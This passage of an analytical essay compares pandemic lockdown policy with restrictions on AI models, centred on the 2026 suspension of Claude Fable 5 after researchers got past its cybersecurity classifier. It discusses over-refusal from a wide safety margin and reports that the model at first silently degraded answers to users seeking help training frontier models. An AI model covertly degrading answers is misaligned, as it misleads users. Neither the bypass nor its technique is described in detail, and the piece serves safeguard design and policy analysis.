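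The groups mixed in practice. Brauner and colleagues noted that Europe's resurgence in autumn 2020 began mostly among people of secondary-school and university age and then spread to older people. England's lockdown protected care homes poorly, even though they were an obvious target for protection, with known addresses and residents at very high risk.

Isolating only infected people would be the narrowest restriction, but officials would have to know who they were. Many young people had no symptoms while apparently carrying as much virus as older patients. Governments often couldn't identify infectious people, so they had to restrict kinds of places, such as nightclubs, which were much easier to find. AI developers face a similar choice between blocking kinds of request and blocking particular users.

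### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government imposed a narrowly written rule on Anthropic, but Anthropic could obey it only by restricting everyone.

Anthropic had released two models with the same underlying abilities on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the public. Its safety classifiers blocked suspect requests and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

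Outsiders found Fable 5 heavily restricted from the start. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says the model's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't test Fable 5 fully because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

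Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, nevertheless found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

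The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company received. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

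The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. It relied on export controls, under which giving a foreign national access to a technology can count as an export even inside the United States. The ban covered many Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

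Nationality was a poor basis for the restriction, even apart from the difficulty of checking it. The order applied to people defending computer systems in allied countries but not to American criminals. Axios notes that Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries from its most advanced models, so much of the order's added effect was to exclude people from friendly countries. A nationality rule makes more sense if the main worry is foreign intelligence services, which might use an ordinary-looking account in a third country, but they could also use an American account.

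Access returned in stages, in an order resembling a reopening that starts with essential workers. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks reached an impasse two days later. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

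Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier aimed at the technique Amazon had found. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and attackers can change their approach.

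### Whether the finding justified a suspension

The government was worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. Models at or above that level would have to go through the administration, so it could make sure the government's own defences were strong enough. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said the government would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

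Anthropic objected that the finding was minor. The technique had uncovered a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, many found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested could produce the same demonstration. The eight included two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The company argued that a general standard of recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly every release by frontier developers.

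Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had obtained the kind of help that defenders need from any AI model. Her view carries some weight because she had read Amazon's report, although Anthropic showed it to her. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Because the same department issued the order, this would be striking support if Anthropic's account is accurate.

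If weaker models can do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented none of it, since an attacker could use one of them instead. This is a strong objection to a suspension over one technique, but it is less convincing as an answer to the government's broader concern. One gap in a safeguard suggests there may be others, and the next might give access to abilities that no weaker model has. Anthropic could reply that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

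The suspension came last, on top of already strict safeguards, much like a stay-at-home order added to closures. Any benefit came mainly from preventing misuse through bypasses that nobody had yet reported, and there is no public estimate of how much misuse that was. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many security experts told Herrera and Nolan that no developer knows how to build them. The government evidently settled for less when it let Fable 5 return with a fix for one known weakness.

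The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic over whom it allowed to use an earlier Mythos model.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to err on the side of blocking, so Fable 5 refuses many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

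Widening the margin has diminishing returns too. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. The figures below are invented, but any classifier that sometimes confuses harmful and harmless requests will show a similar pattern.

| Safety margin | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per additional harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
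| Narrow | 80 | 2,000 | 25 |
| Medium | 95 | 20,000 | 1,200 |
| Wide | 99 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

Whether the last step is worthwhile depends on what the four additional harmful requests could lead to. Blocking 80,000 harmless requests to stop four scam emails would be absurd, but many people would accept it to stop four serious attempts at a biological weapon.

The margin also makes jailbreaks less dangerous. Someone who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches requests that Anthropic would have been fairly comfortable allowing. Anthropic says Amazon's finding was of this kind. If that is right, the wide margin helped cause the dispute, because Amazon would have had no safeguard to bypass if the model had openly allowed such routine work. A developer that uses a wide margin therefore needs to explain to outsiders, before an incident, which blocked requests it considers truly dangerous.

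Users also need to know when a safeguard has affected them, because they can't report a false positive that looks like an ordinary bad answer. Anthropic at first silently lowered the quality of Fable 5's answers to people who wanted help training frontier language models. After an angry reaction, it began openly passing those requests to Opus 4.8, as Understanding AI reports.

A developer can restrict a broad area at first and narrow the restriction as its classifier improves. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the revision of 7 August, about two months later. The company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it to recognise harmless uses in more detail. In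 Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The classifier now usually allows questions about symptoms or laboratory results but still blocks those on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Similarly, better safety measures in schools reduced the need to close them during the pandemic. But the 85% measures how much less the classifier interferes, and Anthropic gives no rate for how well it still protects. It says only that it checked that the new version generally catches harmful and ambiguous requests.

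A narrow margin needs a sharp boundary between dangerous and harmless requests, and in some fields there isn't one. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, which offer far more to attackers than to defenders
- high-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a system to test its security
- low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find
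- benign uses, such as debugging and installing security updates

Fable 5's classifiers should block the first two categories and allow the last. They allow many low-risk requests but block a large fraction of them as a safety margin. The boundary also shifts as other models improve. A vulnerability that only Fable 5 can find belongs in the high-risk category, but once other widely available models can find it too, blocking Fable 5 mostly stops defenders from using the model to find it.

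Better classifiers alone can't separate legitimate from malicious requests in the high-risk category, because a security consultant with a client's permission and a burglar without it may send exactly the same request. Anthropic therefore expects to block work in this category on Fable 5 until it can limit access to people it has good reason to trust.

### Vetted access

Under vetted access, a developer gives the full model only to users it has checked. It doesn't have to decide whether each request is dangerous, but it must identify its users reliably. The June order failed because users couldn't be identified reliably. The law firm Greenberg Traurig responded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* by advising AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality.

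Knowing someone's name or nationality still doesn't reveal what they intend. In the earlier example, 100 of a service's ten million accounts are dangerous. A check that wrongly rejects 1% of honest users would lock out about 100,000 of them to catch at most 100 dangerous users. Vetting works much better for a few hundred organisations that a developer can examine individually, especially if those organisations have a clear need for the blocked abilities.

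Even limiting access to a short list of organisations can cause trouble. When Anthropic introduced its first Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access to 12 partners, all American technology or financial firms, and then to about 40 more American software companies, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers exploited them. The government later approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China, according to the Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

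A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The company named in other press accounts denied any basis for linking it to China. Outsiders can't tell who was right about the company, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about whom to trust, and Anthropic had extended the list before they settled the matter. A vetted-access scheme needs an agreed authority to decide who joins, as well as good information about the applicants.

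A developer also has to ensure that only the people it approved can use the model, because attackers steal keys and some customers resell their access. For the most capable models, it would have to monitor approved accounts for unusual activity, since the initial check can't detect a later theft.

Many services will need to combine the two methods. A classifier can allow a patient's question about a blood test without identifying the patient, but it can't determine from a technical question whether a virologist is making a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals in the field access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

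## Duration, lifting and rebound

A stay-at-home order keeps people apart but does not make them immune. When it ends and contacts return to normal, R returns to roughly its starting value multiplied by the share of people who can still catch the virus. In the imaginary city of a million, measures that start on day 20 end the wave after about 9,500 infections, so more than 99% of residents can still catch it. If they resume their old habits, R rises from 0.8 to 1.98, and one infected visitor can start the epidemic again. This is a rebound, a return of the harm after a restriction ends.

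### Why low case numbers mislead

Governments usually lift restrictions when few people are falling ill. But *Coupled Contagion Dynamics of Fear and Disease* points out that whether an epidemic can grow depends on how many people are susceptible, not on how many are infected. The number infected only affects how long the epidemic takes to return. If the city lifts its measures with 10 new infections in each round instead of 1,000, the epidemic still grows, but it reaches any given size about 33 days later.

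Sydney lifted its influenza restrictions too early in 1919, according to the dates in *Quantifying social distancing arising from pandemic influenza*. After the first cases in late January, the authorities closed theatres and schools, required masks in public places and banned church services and race meetings. Infections stayed low, so the authorities decided the threat had passed and lifted most of the measures on 1 March. Infections then grew exponentially for over three weeks. The growth did not show in daily deaths at first, because deaths came an average of 8.5 days after people fell ill. The authorities reimposed the measures only after 20 people had died in one weekend.

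A city can avoid a rebound if enough people have become immune, through infection or vaccination, or if a milder measure such as contact tracing can keep R below 1 by itself.

### Second waves in 1918

In *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007), Bootsma and Ferguson fitted an epidemic model to weekly deaths in 16 American cities with good records of when measures began and ended in the autumn of 1918. They estimated that the measures reduced total deaths by perhaps 10% to 30%, and that many cities gained little because they acted too late and stopped too early. San Francisco, St Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City did best, cutting transmission by up to 30–50%. All four had a second peak in deaths, according to Scientific American's *Quick Action Slowed Spread of 1918 Flu*. Few cities kept their measures for more than six weeks, according to CIDRAP News'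 *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007).

Lifting the orders may not fully explain the second peaks. Bootsma and Ferguson also found signs that people reduced their contact with others when many were dying, and people presumably increased it again as deaths fell. A city that kept its orders in place might still have had a second peak, though a smaller one.

Ferguson told Scientific American that the cities were largely "just delaying the inevitable". This slightly understates his own results, because even without a vaccine a temporary measure can prevent some infections for good. An unchecked epidemic with an R of 2 infects about 80% of people, well past the 50% at which it stops growing, and slowing it reduces this overshoot.

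A temporary measure can also be too strong. Suppose a city can keep a measure in place for one whole wave but can never repeat it. Suppose also that R starts at 2, no vaccine arrives, and the virus comes back from outside after the measure ends.

| R during the measure | Infected during the measure | Infected afterwards | Total infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (no measure) | 80% | None | 80% |
| 1.4 | 51% | Almost none | 51% |
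| 1.2 | 31% | 34% | 65% |
| Below 1 | Almost none | 80% | 80% |

The strictest measure does no better than none, because it leaves everyone susceptible. *How to minimize the attack rate during multiple influenza outbreaks* (Fung, Antia and Handel, 2012) examined the same problem in a model with separate groups of adults and children. If a government can't repeat its intervention, control that is too strong can be as bad as control that is too weak.

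But the table leaves out the chance of a vaccine, which is the best reason for strict measures. In the last row, almost everyone is still uninfected when the measure ends, so a vaccine that arrives before then could prevent nearly all the deaths, whereas in the second row half the city has already caught the virus. Marc Lipsitch, one of the epidemiologists who studied the 1918 cities, told CIDRAP News that the main benefit of delay is time to develop a vaccine. Cities in 1918 had no prospect of one, but Britain and the United States began vaccinating against Covid-19 in December 2020.

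### Short planned breaks

By autumn 2020 infections were rising again in Europe, and some scientists proposed short lockdowns with a fixed end. Keeling, Guyver-Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Precautionary breaks*, modelled a two-week break timed around the school half-term holiday. They hoped a break announced in advance would do less damage than an emergency lockdown of unknown length.

Their basic calculation uses only three quantities. If infections grow at a rate r per day outside a break and shrink at a rate s per day during one, a break of T days leaves infections at exp(−(r + s)T) times the level they would otherwise have reached and delays the epidemic by T(1 + s/r) days. The table applies these formulas to a two-week break in which infections fall by about 4.5% a day, as they did in Britain in late April 2020.

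| Growth outside the break | Doubling time | Infections at the end, compared with no break | Time gained, including the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a day | 35 days | 60% lower | 46 days |
| 5% a day | 14 days | 74% lower | 27 days |
| 7% a day | 10 days | 80% lower | 23 days |
| 20% a day | 3.5 days | 97% lower | 17 days |

When the virus is spreading fast, a short lockdown prevents more infections but gains less time, because infections soon climb back to their earlier level. At March 2020's growth rate, two weeks of lockdown would have gained only three days beyond the lockdown itself. In Keeling and colleagues' detailed model, the strictest short lockdown reduced deaths up to 1 January by about 37% when growth was slow and 52% when it was fast.

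Wales tried a break of this kind, the "firebreak", from 23 October to 9 November 2020. According to Keeling and colleagues, recorded cases grew by about 4% a day before it took effect, fell by about 4% a day during it and grew by about 6% a day afterwards. At those rates, 100 cases a day would fall to about 53 over 16 days, return to 100 in the next 11 days and reach 200 in the 12 days after that. Wales returned to lockdown on 20 December.

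It is unclear why cases grew faster after the firebreak. People may have socialised more to make up for the two weeks they had missed, or the growth may have come from colder weather or another cause unrelated to the firebreak. If growth would have sped up anyway, the firebreak kept cases at less than a third of what they would otherwise have been. If people's reaction to the firebreak caused all of the extra growth, this reduction would have disappeared in about nine weeks.

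*Temporary “Circuit Breaker” Lockdowns Could Effectively Delay a COVID-19 Second Wave* found in simulations that short lockdowns delayed the peak but changed its size and the total number of infections very little. A delay can still help hospitals if it moves the peak out of the influenza season. The paper also warned that people may shop and socialise more in the days before a lockdown they know is coming.

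Keeling and colleagues thought that a break would succeed only if people obeyed it, advance notice reduced the damage, and the government used the lower case numbers to bring growth below zero. For example, contact tracers can reach a much larger share of contacts when there are few cases. Wales met the last condition only while the firebreak was in force.

Ireland adopted its strictest rules in October 2020 for a planned six weeks and eased them on 1 December. Cases then rose sharply. Partly restoring the rules did not stop the rise, and Ireland restored them in full at the end of the month (Public Health Ontario, 2021). The more contagious Alpha variant was spreading by then, so the easing was not the only cause of the rise. But Ireland had set the end date before anyone could have known about the variant.

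### What governments did with the time gained

Britain's first lockdown gained several months before infections began rising again. England reopened pubs, restaurants and many other businesses on 4 July 2020. Keeling and colleagues estimated that infections in Britain began growing again in mid-August, and by the end of September they were growing exponentially in almost every region. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the country's four governments had entered the first lockdown with a strategy for leaving it. None had paid enough attention to the possibility of a second wave, so they had done very little contingency planning. England went back into lockdown in November and again in January.

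During the pandemic, the virologist Jonathan Ball warned in comments published by the Science Media Centre that without better testing and infection control "we will keep flip-flopping between lockdown and relaxation". A lockdown suppresses infections only while it lasts, so keeping them low afterwards requires some other change.

New Zealand vaccinated most of its people before it reopened. It eliminated the virus in the first half of 2020, kept its borders almost closed and recorded about 50 Covid-19 deaths by the end of 2021. By then more than 90% of people aged 12 and over had received two doses of vaccine. The government eased domestic rules in December 2021 and reopened the border in steps between February and July 2022. Most New Zealanders probably caught the virus eventually, and more than 2,000 died of it in 2022, or about 45 for every 100,000 people. Even so, deaths from all causes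 between 2020 and 2022 were close to the number expected from earlier years.

China also kept deaths very low for almost three years and vaccinated most of its population, but it left many of the people at greatest risk poorly protected. In late November 2022, only about two thirds of people over 80 had completed a first course of vaccination, and about 40% had had a booster. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its zero-Covid policy, in winter and with infections already rising. Within weeks most of the population had caught the virus.

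Nobody knows exactly how many people died. Chinese officials reported about 60,000 Covid-19 deaths in hospitals between 8 December and 12 January. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January, with a range of 710,000 to 4.43 million. They used obituaries from three Chinese universities and internet searches. The range is wide because they had to extrapolate from a few thousand university employees and pensioners to the whole country.

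That is about 133 deaths for every 100,000 people, with a range of 50 to 314. The bottom of the range is close to New Zealand's figure, though New Zealand's covers a full year and counts only deaths attributed to the virus. China was therefore probably hit harder, but how much harder is uncertain. The two countries also used different vaccines. Even the central estimate for China is well under half of the American death rate from Covid-19 up to that point, so China's badly prepared exit did not undo everything the earlier restrictions had achieved. Still, a few more months of vaccinating old people before the exit could probably have saved many lives.

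### How long people keep to the rules

Governments can't always wait until everything is ready before they lift restrictions, because people get tired of them. In surveys of nearly 240,000 people in 14 countries, reported physical distancing fell by about 15% over the first five to six months, after allowing for changes in the rules. In phone data from 124 countries, the extra time people spent at home fell by 44%. Later in the year, adherence recovered slightly. Some of the decline may have been a sensible response to falling deaths or better weather, since the estimates were somewhat smaller when researchers allowed for both.

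Mask-wearing rose over the same months. Masks are cheap and wearing one becomes a habit, while the loneliness and lost income from staying at home build up. A government that needs a measure to last should therefore choose one that people can tolerate for a long time, even if a stricter one would reduce transmission more in its first weeks.

When restrictions hold R just below 1, a small change in behaviour can make infections rise again. If R is 0.97, for example, a 5% rise in contacts is enough to push it above 1. In Hong Kong, Du, Wang and colleagues estimated that compliance was 1.5% to 5.5% lower in the fourth wave than in the third, a few months earlier.

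Duration also seems to affect support more than severity does. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites an experiment in Germany in which people accepted a lockdown less readily the longer it was to last, while its extent made little difference. Those lockdowns were hypothetical, but *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* combined surveys in Denmark and Germany with an experiment on 1,584 people, and found that weariness reduced the intention to follow health advice.

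A safety classifier doesn't depend on goodwill in this way, because it blocks a request whether or not the user approves. A developer can keep one running for years, but customers lose patience when it blocks their harmless requests.

Long restrictions also stopped people from catching other infections and so from building up immunity to them, which could lead to outbreaks once the restrictions were lifted. New Zealand had almost no cases of RSV, a virus that can make babies seriously ill, in the winter of 2020. In 2021, after travel from Australia resumed, laboratories recorded nearly 1,000 cases in five weeks, compared with an average of about 1,700 over a whole winter season before the pandemic. The restrictions had left more small children who had never been exposed to the virus, but had not damaged anyone's immune system.

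### What can return after a restriction on a model

For a misused AI model, the counterpart of the susceptible population is whatever still allows the misuse to succeed, including gaps in the model's safeguards and weaknesses in the people and computer systems under attack. Retraining a classifier or repairing a computer system is more like a vaccine than a lockdown, because the protection lasts after the restriction ends. A repaired system is also protected no matter which model the attacker uses.

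If a developer takes a feature offline and later restores it unchanged, the misuse can return much faster than an epidemic does. People recover from an infection and stop passing it on, so few are infectious when a long lockdown ends, and cases grow from a low level. People who know a jailbreak still know it when the feature returns, so a feature that was producing 50 harmful outputs a day before it went offline may produce 50 on its first day back, or more if the method has spread in the meantime. This kind of misuse also doesn't decline on its own, because a jailbreak keeps working however often people use it, unless the developer notices and responds.

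If a filter blocks only the wording of a known jailbreak, attackers can also use the interval to look for another wording, perhaps by practising on a different model with similar safeguards. Even a good repair may not stop someone who keeps trying. If a classifier blocks a technique 99% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The developer therefore also needs to notice repeated failures and ban the account.

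A developer can check whether a new safeguard repairs a weakness or only hides it by testing the safeguard on attacks not used to build it. If the safeguard catches a much smaller share of these attacks than of the known prompts, it is mostly detecting the old wording, and the misuse is likely to return soon after the restriction ends.

While a model is completely shut down, nobody attacks it, so its developer learns nothing about new methods of attack from real traffic. This is a little like 2020, when fewer people caught RSV and so fewer built up immunity to it. Hired testers can find some of the new methods, but they may not think of everything that thousands of users would try.

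### Easing the biology restrictions on Fable 5

Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards are the best-documented case of a developer loosening a restriction after a repair. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months until the safeguards were better. The broad block let people use Fable 5 for everything else while Anthropic retrained the classifier, which was ready in August.

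Anthropic improved its classifier before easing the restriction and eased only the part that the improvement covered, unlike the governments that reopened in the summer of 2020. It kept the block on fields such as virology and toxicology, where harmless and dangerous work can look the same. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril starting from toxic components of snake venom.

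Professionals in these fields can get looser safeguards on other Claude models through Anthropic's verification programme. The company has eased its restrictions in two ways, for everyone on questions that a classifier can sort and for verified people on some questions that it can't. This resembles a government that lets vaccinated people travel before it lifts the rules for everyone.

A developer can check, without blocking anyone, whether misuse returned after the August change. It can keep the old, broad classifier running in the background to flag requests without stopping them, and have people review a random sample of those that only the old classifier flags. If the harmful share is higher than expected, the developer can tighten the new classifier within hours, whereas governments in 2020 needed weeks to reverse a reopening. But it can't take back answers the model has already given,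 so quick reversal protects much better against spam than against help with a weapon. For the gravest dangers, the developer should test before it loosens any restrictions.

### End dates and end conditions

A restriction can end on a set date or when a stated condition holds. Ireland's six-week restrictions and the Welsh firebreak had end dates. A date lets people plan, which makes a restriction less damaging and probably easier to accept. It also puts pressure on whoever has to fix the problem. But the date may arrive before the problem is fixed. Unlike a virus, organised attackers misusing an AI model could also wait for the date.

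An end condition ties the restriction to the state of the problem, but the condition may never be met. China's zero-Covid policy in effect required infections to disappear, which became close to impossible once the highly contagious Omicron variant arrived. The policy lasted until protests, costs and spreading infections overwhelmed it, then ended almost all at once. A condition can also be so vague that nobody can tell whether it has been met, or the people who set it can change it when it becomes inconvenient.

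In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes several restrictions the company has placed on itself. These end in different ways, and news reports partly confused them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay in releasing a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, makes clear that the delay applies to pretraining, the first main stage of building the next model. The pause on general release is a separate restriction.

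| Restriction | When it ends | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones | After 14 days | The time passes without anyone finding the problem |
| Delay in pretraining the next model | After at least six weeks, or later if progress is unsatisfactory | The company alone decides what is satisfactory |
| Pause on general release of new frontier models | When the misuse classifiers are better | No fixed end, and the standard could slip |

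Only the release pause is mainly about misuse. Amodei, quoted by Johnson, says it lasts "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", because the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. This is the right kind of condition because it specifies the fix that would prevent the misuse from following the release. The pause is also less disruptive than withdrawing a model already in use, because no customer loses a tool they depend on for work.

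There is some evidence that Anthropic is using the time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. That is far more than Britain's governments did to prepare for a second wave, but staff numbers measure effort rather than results. "Improve" could mean making a classifier slightly better or ten times better. Anthropic also sets the standard, judges whether its classifiers meet it and loses sales until they do.

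The company has changed a condition of this kind before. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that it dropped a promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds, and committed instead to building safeguards and publishing safety evaluations. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the world could end up less safe. That argument may be correct, but it would apply just as well to the release pause if a competitor launched a stronger model next month.

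Outsiders could make the condition firmer. According to Johnson, evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture already have access to Anthropic's models similar to what its employees have. Anthropic could publish a measurable standard, such as the share of newly written attacks its classifiers must catch and the share of harmless requests they may block. The evaluators could then report whether the classifiers meet it.

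England combined dates and conditions when it left its third lockdown in 2021. The government set an earliest date for each of four steps, at least five weeks apart, so that it could see the effect of one step before taking the next. Before each step it checked the progress of vaccination, the evidence that vaccines were working, the pressure on hospitals and the threat from new variants. When the Delta variant spread, it postponed the last step by four weeks, from 21 June to 19 July, and used the time to vaccinate more people.

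A developer could adapt this staged approach to a model it has restricted after misuse. It would need much less than five weeks between steps, because it can detect misuse in its logs sooner than governments could detect infections from hospital admissions. It would also need a deadline for either lifting the restriction or publishing its reasons for keeping it. Without a deadline, an emergency block could easily become permanent, because blocked harmless requests attract far less attention than a single successful attack.

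## Costs, evasion and substitution

Whether to keep a restriction depends on the harm it does. The harm done by Covid-19 restrictions is as hard to isolate as their effect on infections. Shops and restaurants emptied in the spring of 2020, but many of their customers would have stayed away without any order.

### The cost of the virus and the cost of the orders

*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) separated the two costs using mobile phone data on visits to 2.25 million American businesses. It compared similar businesses that were under different local rules but in the same commuting zone, an area within which people live and work. For example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island had a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the river in Iowa, did not. People on both sides faced much the same risk and heard much the same news.

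Visits to businesses fell by about 60% between early March and mid-April. A simple comparison of counties and weeks with and without an order suggested that orders cut visits by about half. When Goolsbee and Syverson compared only businesses in the same commuting zone and week, the estimate fell to about 7%. They concluded that the orders explained 7 of the 60 percentage points and that people's own choices explained most of the rest. This is consistent with fear of infection, since visits fell by over 70% at the largest businesses in each industry but only about 45% at the smallest. Lifting the orders also had a small effect. Activity fell by 8% when governments imposed the orders and rose by 5% when governments repealed them.

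A border comparison misses any effect an order has on both sides of the border. If the Illinois order convinced people in Iowa that the virus was dangerous, visits would have fallen in both states, and the method would attribute that fall to fear rather than to the order. The data also end in mid-May 2020 and measure visits rather than spending.

Bank records from Scandinavia show a similar result. Denmark began closing schools and much of public life on 11 March 2020, and a week later closed shopping malls, hairdressers and restaurant dining rooms. Sweden left most private businesses open. Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues (2020) compared spending in the two countries, using accounts from about 860,000 customers of one large bank. Spending fell by about 25% in Sweden and by a further 4 percentage points (range 3 to 5) in Denmark.

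During the Danish closures, young adults in Denmark cut their spending by around 10% more than young Swedes, while old people cut theirs by around 5% less than old Swedes, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (2020). Older Danes probably felt safer going to the shops because the closures reduced infections. An early version of the study, Andersen, Hansen and colleagues' *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending* (2020), noted that weekly deaths were still about 40% above normal in Sweden when they had fallen to about 2% above normal in Denmark. A four-percentage-point loss of spending seems small if the closures caused even part of that difference. But the spending data stop on 5 April, less than four weeks after the closures began, and businesses that could survive one month without customers might fail if closures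 lasted six.

An order that barely changed where people went also can't have prevented most of the infections, unless the few visits it stopped were by far the most dangerous. The American data therefore make it hard to argue either that stay-at-home orders wrecked the economy and did nothing for health, or that they saved enormous numbers of lives without harming the economy.

### The dispute over 1918

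Some economists suggested that restrictions might even pay for themselves. Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner found in 2020 that American cities with stricter measures against influenza in 1918 did no worse economically in the following years and, if anything, grew faster. The three economists relied mainly on manufacturing employment data from 43 cities.

Lilley, Lilley and Rinaldi (2020), in *Public Health Interventions and Economic Growth*, objected that the stricter cities had been growing faster before the pandemic. When they allowed for this, the estimated effect became "a noisy zero", which could hide a substantial gain or loss.

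Correia, Luck and Verner replied in *Response to Lilley, Lilley, and Rinaldi (2020)* that their critics had relied on estimates of 1917 populations. The Census Bureau had made these estimates by extending the growth from 1900 to 1910 in a straight line, which put Spokane more than 50% above its count in both the 1910 and 1920 censuses. When Correia and colleagues controlled for population in 1900 and 1910 instead, the stricter cities again did no worse.

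That correction settles less than it seems to. Figures projected from the 1900 and 1910 censuses add little to the censuses themselves, so the two teams controlled for nearly the same thing and still drew different conclusions. The Economics Observatory cites the original paper as an example of very fragile research on the 1918 influenza, and Correia and colleagues themselves call their evidence indicative, not conclusive. With more cities and controls for earlier growth, the estimated effect on manufacturing employment in 1919 ranges from 1% lower to 20% higher. This is fair evidence against a large lasting loss but weak evidence of a gain. The 1918 measures were also milder than those of 2020, and most cities kept them for only a few weeks.

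### Learning lost while schools were closed

The learning that children lost when schools closed doesn't appear in phone data or bank records, and it could be measured only once they sat a test. *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* provided an early measure by comparing Dutch primary pupils' progress with that of pupils in earlier years. After about eight weeks of closure, they were 0.08 standard deviations behind, or about a fifth of what a pupil normally learns in a year. Eight weeks is also about a fifth of a school year, so the average pupil seems to have learned almost nothing at home. The loss was up to 60% larger in less-educated households.

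Results from other countries took longer. In 2023 Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues pooled 42 studies from 15 countries. According to *Effective remediation programs for vulnerable students to overcome learning loss*, they found an average learning loss of 0.14 standard deviations, with larger losses among poorer pupils. They equated the average loss to about 35% of a school year. Another pooled analysis, *The impact of Covid-19 on student achievement*, used a more balanced set of countries and found a loss of 0.19 standard deviations, with larger losses in maths and science than in other subjects.

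Learning losses expressed in months of schooling are harder to compare. *The Impact of COVID-19 in Brazil Through an Educational Neuroscience Lens* cites a loss of 0.14 standard deviations in maths on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and equates it with about seven months. Betthäuser and colleagues equate a loss of the same size with about a third of a year. Older pupils' scores rise more slowly from year to year, so the same loss represents more months of teaching for them.

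Closures probably didn't cause all of this loss, since illness and worry disrupted learning too. But few parents would have kept their children home for months if the schools had stayed open, so the finding that orders added little to the cost doesn't apply to schools. *Optimal pandemic control strategies and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions* estimated that closing schools was one of the most effective ways to reduce transmission in the United States but wasn't worth its cost.

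### Why the low cost of the orders does not carry over

Fear of infection kept people out of restaurants, but fraudsters and people who use an AI model to debug software have little reason of their own to stop when the developer discovers misuse. If the developer then restricts the model, the restriction causes nearly all of the fall in use, and so nearly all of the benefit and the cost.

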